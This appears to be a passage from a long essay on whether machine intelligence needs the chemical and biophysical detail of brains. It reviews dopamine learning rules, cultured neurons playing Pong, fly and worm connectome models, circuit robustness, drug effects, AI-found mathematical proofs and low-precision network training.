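Here r is the reward, V is how much future reward the animal expects, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and comes as a surprise, δ is 1. Once the animal fully expects the juice, δ is 0, and if the juice then doesn't come, δ is −1.

Computer scientists developed this method before anyone connected it with dopamine, and it needs no chemistry. A program can also reproduce the way a delayed signal changes the right synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* describes three-factor rules, in which activity in two connected neurons leaves an eligibility trace that a neuromodulator later turns into a lasting change. A program multiplies the trace by the value of the signal. Dopamine also affects movement and motivation in ways the formula doesn't cover.

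There is now good evidence that endocannabinoids, molecules that neurons make and that act on the same receptors as cannabis, also matter for learning from a single event. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) put a piece of tape, sticky side up, in a box with a mouse. The mouse usually sniffed it, got stuck and pulled it off. When the mice met a new piece a day or more later, many kept away, and the share that touched the tape within 15 seconds fell from 71% to 29%. Contact shorter than five seconds was enough for 58% of the mice to learn, and other mice still avoided the tape after a month.

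Piette and colleagues also measured the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a region that helps select actions. Of the 11 mice whose connections grew stronger, 10 had touched the tape for 20 seconds or less. Disrupting the endocannabinoid pathway, either genetically or with a drug, impaired one-shot learning.

Mice that had been stuck for longer could learn to avoid the tape without strengthening these connections. A mouse brain seems to have more than one way to learn this, and endocannabinoids matter most when the experience is short. In the team's computer model of the synapse, the recorded activity was enough to trigger the strengthening, but the team didn't test whether a network of such synapses would learn to avoid the tape.

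Less is known about glia. In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues transplanted human glial precursor cells into newborn mice. The mice grew up with many human astrocytes in their brains and learned faster than other mice on several tests. So astrocytes can affect the speed of learning, and human astrocytes may increase it more than mouse ones do. The experiment can't show whether astrocytes process information or just help nearby neurons work better. Leo Kozachkov, Dmitry Krotov and colleagues have shown mathematically that a network of neurons and astrocytes could carry out the core computation of a transformer. If astrocytes do work like that, language models built on transformers already do the same computation without them.

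Cao would object to considering the chemicals one at a time. Each has several jobs, the jobs overlap, and cognition may depend on how they combine. That would explain why removing one molecule tends to disturb many things at once. But the overlap may exist simply because molecules that are already present are easy for evolution to reuse. Parkinson's disease damages both movement and learning from reward because both rely on dopamine, and it is hard to see how sharing dopamine makes anyone more intelligent. A programmer can use a separate variable for each job. Cao's objection would matter for machines if the combination did something useful that separate rules could not, but nobody has yet identified such a thing.

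### Neurons in a dish play Pong

Giving living neurons and machines the same task is a more direct way to compare them. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew human or mouse cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Most of the team worked at or with Cortical Labs, an Australian company that develops such systems.

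Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. Which electrode was used indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance. Activity in some other parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity elsewhere moved it down. The neurons received a short, regular burst of pulses after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. Kagan and colleagues expected the neurons to reorganise their activity to avoid unpredictable input, and so to hit the ball more often.

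The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. The main experiment had 138 sessions with 11 human cultures and 101 with 9 mouse cultures. Both kinds of culture produced longer rallies in the later period. Chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random did not improve. In a second experiment, cultures improved only if they got the usual feedback. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback after a miss did not improve.

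The controls make it likely that the feedback changed how the neurons behaved. But many sessions came from the same few cultures, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of sessions from separate cultures would. The human cultures overtook the controls, but they started out playing worse, which exaggerates their improvement. When the researchers tested cultures for three days, they found no significant improvement from one day to the next, so the experiment provides little evidence about lifelong learning.

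Most of the public argument was about terminology. Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, meaning that the cells respond to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists. One expert told the Science Media Centre that the cultures' behaviours were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

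*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) then compared the cultures with three standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. Each algorithm got 70 rallies, about as many as a culture played in a session. The cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than all three algorithms, and only the cultures' rallies became significantly longer. The algorithms overtook the cultures when they had tens of thousands of rallies to learn from.

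Khajehnejad and colleagues infer that making artificial networks larger may not be enough, and that machines may need different algorithms or even a different material. For that to follow, the comparison has to be fair, and the details in an earlier version, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, raise doubts. The cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is almost exactly what a player needs to know. The algorithms received one of three other inputs:

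| Input to the algorithms | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The change between two images of 40 × 40 pixels | They have to learn to find the ball and paddle among 1,600 numbers |
| The change in the coordinates of the ball and paddle | They learn how far each has moved, but not where it is |
| The ball's position, in a form like the cultures' input | They aren't told where the paddle is |

The third input was meant to be the closest match. But an algorithm that receives the ball's height and not the paddle's can't determine whether to move up or down unless it stores its own past moves, which standard versions of these algorithms don't do. Even so, A2C with this input had a significantly larger share of long rallies than the human cell cultures, though a rally counted as long after only three hits in a row.

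The choice of opponents also favoured the neurons. Deep reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, and its networks start from random weights. Khajehnejad and colleagues searched only a limited range of settings and didn't test model-based methods, which learn how the game works and usually need fewer examples. They did test an algorithm based on active inference, the theory behind the cultures' feedback, and it learned faster than the standard ones. A table with one entry for each combination of the eight ball positions and two directions of movement would be an even simpler opponent. It would have only 16 numbers to learn, and 70 rallies might well be enough.

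The neurons had disadvantages, such as a crude connection to the game and no body or normal brain structure. They also had a head start, since evolution had already shaped their ability to learn. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, count this as a kind of pre-training. The game experiment shows that about a million living cells can improve at a simple task within minutes, and that three particular algorithms need more practice. It doesn't show that a digital system can't learn as quickly, and even if none could, the experiment wouldn't reveal which part of the cell was responsible.

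Newer work uses brain organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of neural tissue. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reported in February that organoids had learned to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. They succeeded 46% of the time with training signals adapted to their performance, compared with 4.5% with random ones. An artificial reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the adapted signals, so the tissue and software achieved this result together, and the experiment didn't compare them.

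### Which mechanisms have a substitute?

The evidence that brains use these mechanisms is much more even than the evidence about whether anything simpler could replace them.

| Mechanism | Evidence that the brain uses it | Has an abstract rule reproduced its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot plasticity in the hippocampus | Strong | Yes, for forming place fields and for storing and recalling patterns |
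| Error signals in dendrites | Promising, from one task in mice | Yes on small tasks, and backpropagation does the same job on large ones |
| Memory inside cells | Good for timing in Purkinje cells, weak for anything broader | Timing is easy to program; the rest is untestable until someone finds the code |
| Dopamine | Strong | Yes for prediction errors, but not for all its other roles |
| Endocannabinoids | Good for brief experiences in mice | A model reproduces the change in the synapse, but its effect on learning is untested |
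| Astrocytes | Good that they affect learning, unclear how | Only in theory |

Researchers have been able to write a rule for every mechanism whose contribution to learning they understand. This is limited evidence that rules can describe every mechanism, because being able to write the rule is much of what they mean by understanding. The harder cases are mechanisms whose contribution is still unknown, and a rule may or may not be able to describe it.

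No one has shown that the rules are enough when combined, either. A good test would build one network with all of them and let it learn from single events for months, without replaying stored training data. If it kept forgetting, or needed far more examples than an animal, researchers could add chemical detail step by step and see what helped. Cao's view would gain support if no single addition made much difference but a realistic mixture of them did.

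## How much detail can be left out or disturbed before function fails?

Researchers can find out which details matter by adding chemical detail to a simple network until it learns like an animal, or by starting with a real brain and taking detail away. Fruit flies suit the second approach because researchers have traced the wiring of the whole adult brain in electron-microscope images. The resulting map, a connectome, lists which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It doesn't record ion channels, most receptors or anything that changes over time.

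### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a connectome into a working model of 127,400 fly neurons. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

T dv/dt = g − (v − V)

τ dg/dt = −g

v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input left over from recent spikes. T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and returns to rest. Each spike changes g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between the two cells, upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

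The model uses point neurons and includes no chemistry beyond the sign of each connection. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work on flies, so their only free parameter was the 0.275, which they chose to make the model respond to sugar.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in 1 of 100 runs.

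They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types it predicted would not do this also did. Because only 14 types caused extension, a model that predicted no extension every time would have been right about 92 of the 106. This model's more impressive result was finding 10 of those 14 with a single false positive. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding these 106.

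Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but not when the sugar was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both results.

The model's failures are just as useful. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but doesn't have this effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues think Phantom works by silencing another neuron that normally suppresses feeding. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so there is nothing for Phantom to silence. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but had no role in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can signal to cells without a direct connection. In Usnea alone, they suppressed a gene that neurons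 need to make neuropeptides, and this had the same effect as silencing the cells. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, so it couldn't have reproduced Usnea's role.

The shuffling test may exaggerate how much the exact wiring matters, because the shuffled networks kept a parameter chosen to suit the real one. Liu (2026) didn't test the feeding circuit, but *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* shows how misleading that choice can be in models of other fly circuits. In a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, the model recalled smells nine percentage points more accurately with the real output wiring than with a shuffled version, even when each version had its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings that fit recordings from flies, the real wiring did nine points worse. At the mix of active cells that the recordings imply, the model with the real wiring couldn't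 learn at all, so something else in the model must be wrong. Other results held up under every method, including the benefit of separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment.

### The same neurons in a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same neuron model, with every value unchanged, to a connectome that includes the fly's nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways whose effects in flies are known, using criteria they had written down in advance, and seven passed.

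Several of the others failed because of something a connectome leaves out. In a fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump. The model's giant fibre fired, but the motor neuron for the jump did not. In real flies, gap junctions let current pass directly between the two cells, but the connectome contains only their few chemical synapses. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for the gap junctions, the pathway worked. Some steering neurons affected the legs properly only when the rest of the network had some background activity, because they work by reducing existing activity.

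They also put the network in a simulated fly body, where it reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas. A rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections, reached 18%. In these tests a hand-written rule, not the network, calculated which way to turn from the difference in smell between left and right. The network supplied the strength of the attraction or repulsion, and its leg neurons set the pace.

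A trained connection between brain and body can hide even more missing or wrong detail in a brain model. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington used a network based on a worm's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. According to Minnick and colleagues, the body walked like a fly. If a network based on a worm's connectome can do this, lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is right. Brunton released the work in response to the company Eon Systems, which had announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests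 of success.

Minnick and colleagues also removed neurons. In an arena with three odour sources, the intact fly reached all three. With a random 20% of its neurons removed, it reached 2.5 on average, and with half removed, 0.3. But removing just the 1% of neurons with the most synapses left it unable to reach any, mostly because its legs barely moved.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, found a similar contrast in a simulation of fly walking. A circuit of 148 neurons was enough to produce the walking rhythm, but removing any one of three particular neurons stopped it. Which neurons could be removed also depended on the task and on how much error the researchers allowed. So we can learn little from the fraction of a brain that can be removed unless we also know what was removed and what the rest still had to do.

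### A simpler visual cortex

The fly models show what simple neurons can do, but nobody has run a detailed version of the same brain for comparison. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018) made that comparison for part of the mouse's visual cortex in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*. Their main model had 45,000 neurons. The 10,000 in the centre each had realistic branches, divided into 100 to 200 compartments, and ten types of active channel at the cell body. Arkhipov and colleagues showed the model gratings, flashes and films, and compared its activity with recordings from mice. They then replaced the detailed neurons with point neurons, kept the same wiring and inputs, and tuned the new model in the same way.

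The simplified model behaved much like the detailed one. In both, neurons responded selectively to lines at a particular angle, and this selectivity depended on stronger connections between neurons that preferred similar angles. Changing this connection rule did far more damage than simplifying the neurons.

The numbers fitted less well, however. In mice, about 36% of the excitatory input to these neurons comes directly from the thalamus, and the rest from other cortical neurons. The detailed model gave 41%. Point neurons gave 53% if their synapses acted instantly and 68% if they acted gradually. The detailed model also had a rhythm of about 20 cycles per second, which largely disappeared in point neurons with instant synapses. A rhythm of 10 to 20 cycles per second returned with gradual synapses, so the point neurons mainly needed a better description of timing.

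Arkhipov and colleagues tuned each model on only two half-second stimuli, and they accept that better tuning might bring the point neurons closer to the data. A more serious limitation is that even their detailed neurons had active channels only at the cell body. Neither version could produce dendritic spikes, so the comparison can't show whether the cortex needs them. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes later models of the same region with 230,000 neurons, in both detailed and point-neuron versions.

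### Why the worm is still hard

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Heninger used the lack of a working emulation of the worm as evidence that brains are very hard to copy. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that signals in the worm often don't follow the wiring, which helps explain the difficulty.

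Randi and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms, and recorded how the other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. The simulation did worse than a model that predicted the average response for every pair. It still did poorly when they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements without adding new connections.

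Part of the explanation is that worm neurons can also signal each other without direct connections, by releasing neuropeptides. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues activated it. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, three of the strongest responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second. But the wiring predicted signals only slightly better in the mutants, so neuropeptides can't be the whole explanation.

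The worm may be an extreme case. It is a millimetre long, so a chemical can drift quickly between neurons. Randi and colleagues note that this may work less well in a larger brain. Their worms also carried so many added genes that they were much less active than normal worms.

This is strong evidence that a connectome isn't enough to reproduce a worm's brain, but it doesn't show that a computer can't reproduce one. Randi and colleagues fitted a function to each measured response to describe how one neuron's activity changes another's. A simulation built from these functions predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, without modeling any molecules. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes another network model, of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling.

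*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow progress largely to missing data. For example, researchers have made electrical recordings of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so modellers have to use values from other animals. No one has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, fast enough to detect every spike.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details an emulation needs "central" and "unresolved". They list gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is poorly understood. Experts disagree on whether copying a brain neuron by neuron would be enough or a copy would have to include individual molecules. They recommend collecting as much detail as possible from worms, young zebrafish and flies, and then using models to find out which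 details matter.

They define an emulation as something that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain, so their open question is mostly about whether that behaviour depends on how the brain implements it.

### One rhythm from very different circuits

Living animals also provide evidence, because no two have exactly the same brain. The best-studied example is the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters that Byrnes used in his argument with Heninger. In one part of it, three kinds of neuron repeatedly fire in a fixed order.

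In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely this circuit has to be built. They simulated a version with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell, and each neuron had five or six versions with different ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

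About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of the rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, matched on all 15. Among these, six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

These circuits were simulated, and the circuits in real animals might still vary little. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned the conclusion on those grounds in *Models wagging the dog*, using their own experiments and models. Later measurements have mostly supported Prinz and colleagues. *Combining Old and New Tricks* reports that ion channel levels vary substantially between animals of the same species, and even between neurons of the same type. *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* studies how a neuron's branching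 shape varies from crab to crab.

The variation can be harmful in some conditions. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits with the same rhythm can have hidden differences that appear only when something disturbs them. Two crabs might have the same rhythm in normal conditions, but only one might keep it in extreme conditions.

The circuit's tolerance has limits. Almost 98% of the combinations failed to match a lobster's rhythm, so the circuit's parts can vary widely only if they vary together. A strong current in one channel may need a strong opposing current in another. Fournier, Alonso and Marder built 100 model circuits that produced similar rhythms with different parameters, then changed the parameters at random (*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, 2025). All 100 were more sensitive to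 changes in their ion channels than in their synapses.

This supports the view that biophysical details missing from standard artificial networks, such as ion channels, matter to the brain. But the sensitivity comes from how the lobster makes its rhythm. Byrnes's one line of code has no ion channels, so it doesn't depend on their balance.

### Failing synapses, drifting codes and cooled brains

Larger brains tolerate a lot of disorder. In 1994 Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported that single synapses in the rat hippocampus failed to pass on more than half of the spikes that reached them. Averaging across many synapses can make up for this. If 1,000 synapses each have an even chance of transmitting a spike, the number that do will usually be within 16 of 500, or about 3%. Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex had similar failures, yet some of its neurons responded to a stimulus with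 nearly the same spikes every time.

Individual neurons can also change what they respond to. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues followed place cells in mice that repeatedly visited the same track over several weeks. Only 15% to 25% of the cells that marked places in one session did so in any other given session, but the activity of the group still indicated where the mouse was. In 2017 Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues found similar changes in another brain region, the parietal cortex, while mice continued to perform well on a familiar maze task. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and they don't know how much of it is random and how much comes from continued learning.

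Drift counts against the view that an ability depends on keeping the brain in a very particular state, because the mice kept the ability while the neurons that supported it changed. But the neurons that took over were also living neurons, so drift doesn't show that something simpler than a neuron could have taken over.

Memories can survive a period with almost no electrical activity in the brain. For some operations on the heart and aorta, surgeons cool a patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation. The EEG goes flat, but patients usually wake with their memories and personality intact. In the 1950s Radoslav Andjus and colleagues cooled rats almost to freezing, until their hearts stopped, and found that the revived rats still remembered what they had learned before the cooling.

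Long-term memory therefore can't depend on an unbroken pattern of activity, chaotic or otherwise. It must be stored in something that lasts through the cold, such as synaptic structure or the molecules inside cells. Cooling preserves all of these, so we can't learn from it which of them a copy would need. We also can't learn whether thinking could do without the activity, because nobody thinks while the EEG is flat.

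### Drugs that act on one receptor

Brains can tolerate all this, yet a few milligrams of a drug can disrupt thought. Ketamine works mainly by blocking NMDA receptors, which also produce one kind of dendritic spike. In 1994 John Krystal and colleagues gave healthy volunteers ketamine in doses too low to make them unconscious. The volunteers had distorted perceptions and disorganised thoughts, and did worse on tests of memory and attention. Scopolamine, which blocks one family of receptors for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, makes it hard to form new memories. In 1998 Franz Vollenweider and colleagues found that blocking a single type of serotonin receptor beforehand prevented the hallucinations caused by psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms.

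Failing synapses cause independent errors, which tend to cancel out, whereas a drug changes every receptor of one type in the same direction. If a drug halves the strength of all 1,000 synapses in the earlier example, the total input to the neuron falls by half every time, and averaging cannot restore it. The drug also acts too quickly for the brain to adjust its other parts, as a lobster can while it grows. Similarly, the simulated flies that lost neurons at random did better than those that lost their most connected ones, because random losses are spread thinly over many pathways.

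These drugs show only that the brain, as built, needs particular receptors, as did the drug that stopped the rat from learning where the platform was. Ketamine's effect would be evidence for a stronger claim if nothing simpler could replace the function of NMDA receptors. Spieler and colleagues' small network was a simpler replacement for a single simulated neuron, but nobody has tried such a replacement in a circuit that thinks.

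### What tolerance can prove

A neural circuit may work with many different levels of an ion channel and still fail if the channel is missing. Most of the evidence from living animals is about how precisely such features have to be set. It counts against the idea that a copy of a brain would need every value exactly right, a requirement that would make emulation much harder. It is weaker evidence that a copy could leave a feature out.

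The models provide that evidence because they omit features altogether. Shiu and colleagues left dendrites, differences between cell types and neuromodulation out of their model, and it still predicted most of the feeding response. None of these features is therefore necessary for that prediction, in any of the three senses.

Tolerance can also depend on biophysics that a model leaves out. Neurons adjust their channels and synapses when their activity strays too far from normal, and this may be how a growing lobster finds one of the few combinations that work. A simulation doesn't need this adjustment if someone has already chosen good values. But a machine that had to work for years while its parts changed would need some form of correction, though not necessarily the one cells use.

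The feeding response is also a very easy test. Even with the strongest sugar signal, only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons fired, or about 0.4%. The signal crosses a few synapses between the taste neurons and the muscle, and the outcome is whether the proboscis moves. The model has no learning, hunger or spontaneous activity. Someone working out a proof has to keep ideas in mind for minutes, combine them in new ways and notice mistakes. If a missing feature mattered only for abilities like these, a feeding test couldn't show that.

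Small errors can also matter much more when activity circulates than when it passes straight through. In Minnick and colleagues' model, one class of synapse in the smell pathway was too strong, so about 68% of the mushroom body's main neurons responded to any odour, compared with 5% to 10% in real flies, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The simulated fly could still find its way to an odour. But when Minnick and colleagues tried to teach it to avoid one, it learned to do so even if the odour had been absent during the punishment, which means it had not linked the two.

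Learning was therefore more sensitive to this detail than navigation, and more demanding abilities might depend on details that neither test revealed. Minnick and colleagues fixed the problem simply by reducing the strength of that class of synapse to 15% of its original value. The fly then learned to avoid the odour only if punishment had accompanied it.

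## What do artificial networks that match human abilities show?

In 2026 digital networks proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so we can apply the counterexample test to an ability that demands far more of a brain than extending a proboscis. If a system can find such proofs without some feature of the brain, that feature isn't strictly necessary for finding them.

### Proofs that nobody had found

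The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, if a smooth force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

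About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran on an internal OpenAI model and could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The second result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n on/off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is on, or B is on, or C is off". Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the exponent in the new algorithm's running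 time as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

OpenAI's algorithm won't make practical problems faster to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. But the refutation is a reason to doubt the argument that the brain must use a special method because no fast digital one is known. Researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis, and it was refuted after 27 years.

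Scores on problems with known answers have risen too. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as joint work with Claude. Because a mathematician took part, the proof is weaker evidence of what a network can do without one.

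### What the proofs refute

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the designs of these models, but the models run on digital chips, and the leading language models whose designs are public have no membranes, neurotransmitters, spikes or dendritic trees. These features are therefore not strictly necessary for finding a proof that experts had failed to find. They aren't practically necessary either, since two companies could afford the computation. This doesn't count against implementation dependence, because ketamine would still impair a mathematician's thinking.

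The models may still do some of what these features do. A transformer multiplies signals together to work out which earlier words matter to the current one, so its response to two inputs together can exceed the sum of its responses to each alone. If dendritic spikes matter only because they combine inputs in this way, the models already have an equivalent.

Language models also have something like chaos. They choose each word partly based on the words they have already written, so one changed word near the start of an answer can alter everything after it. Their success therefore doesn't rule out that intelligence needs some sensitivity to small differences, but it shows that, for this kind of mathematics, the sensitivity doesn't have to come from molecules in a cell or from continuous quantities that a digital machine can only approximate.

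### Coarse numbers and noisy weights

Engineers often train networks with 16-bit numbers, which seem to be much more precise than the strengths of synapses. A sceptic might suspect that digital networks can work without analog signals only because they imitate them very precisely. Researchers can test this by using less precise numbers.

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, fewer than the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues estimated. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit arithmetic. Its errors stayed close to those of an 8-bit version throughout training.

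Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed from the loss in 16-bit training by less than 1.2% for the smaller model and less than 0.81% for the larger one.

These models weren't entirely 4-bit. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, which extends their range, and Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. When they used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer, training of the smaller model broke down after about 300 billion tokens. So some parts of a network need more precision, but 16 bits is still an ordinary digital format.

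Randomness can make coarse arithmetic work better. If 0.3 always rounds down to 0, a small correction disappears, but if it rounds up to 1 three times out of ten, the corrections are right on average. Agrusa and colleagues did better still with a method that applies random rotations to some of the numbers before rounding them. Feng and Du think brains learn well because of random variation. It also helps artificial networks learn, but in these networks software supplies it.

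Physical noise in a synapse or an analog chip differs from rounding. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, studied this noise by running language models partly on analog chips. In one test, the errors in the weights had a standard deviation of about 15% of each weight's size. In two small models (45 million and 125 million parameters), the loss rose by only 1.14% and 0.75%. But Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

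Those numbers measure different things, since slightly worse guesses at each word can add up to a wrong answer after many steps. Llama-3 can't change a word after writing it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the solution. The model LLaDA fills in its answer over several rounds and can leave uncertain words until later. Its score fell less, from 70.2% to 62.8%. In experiments on smaller models of this type, delaying when a word became final greatly reduced later errors.

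Llama-3 stayed within 2% of its normal score only when the errors were about 3% or smaller. Bartol and colleagues found that pairs of synapses with the same history typically varied in size by about 8%. The comparison is loose, but brains may well tolerate more imprecision than an ordinary language model. Models can learn some of that tolerance. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) left the original weights of Llama models unchanged and trained a small set of extra ones to cope with noisy analog computation, which improved the models' predictions.

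### What similarity to the brain adds

A machine doesn't have to resemble a brain to be a counterexample, but if it resembles one, it also provides evidence about whether the brain's own method depends on the details the machine leaves out.

Researchers compare a network with a brain by giving both the same pictures or words. They use part of the data to find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts the activity of each recorded neuron or brain area, then test the prediction on the rest. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, even though nobody had trained it to match neurons.

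Similar results exist for language. In a 2025 study, Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues used electrodes in the brains of four epilepsy patients to record brain activity during about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They predicted this activity from the internal activity of Whisper, a speech-recognition network, in conversations they had not used to fit the predictions.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues explained why such matches can mislead. In ordinary photographs, for example, an object's shape and texture go together, so a network that recognises elephants by their skin could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to their outline. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had separated shape from texture in 2018 with pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People usually saw a cat, while standard networks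 tended to answer "elephant".

Comparisons between language models and the brain have similar problems. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined some widely used brain recordings. Earlier researchers had split measurements made close together in time, which tend to be alike, between the data for fitting and the data for testing. With the data divided that way, a trivial model that used only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than language models did.

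Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one factor at a time. Using a network to choose new stimuli is another test that is harder than predicting old recordings. In 2024 Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used a model based on GPT-2 to find sentences that should strongly increase or reduce activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had those effects in people whose data wasn't used to build the model. This is good evidence that the network captures something the language areas respond to, though the network and the brain may still process sentences differently.

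An explanation of why the similarities arise would be a better reason to take them seriously. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) propose one in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, arguing that a few simple constraints, combined with the demands of a task, are enough to produce brain-like responses down to single neurons. The two constraints they stress most are that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

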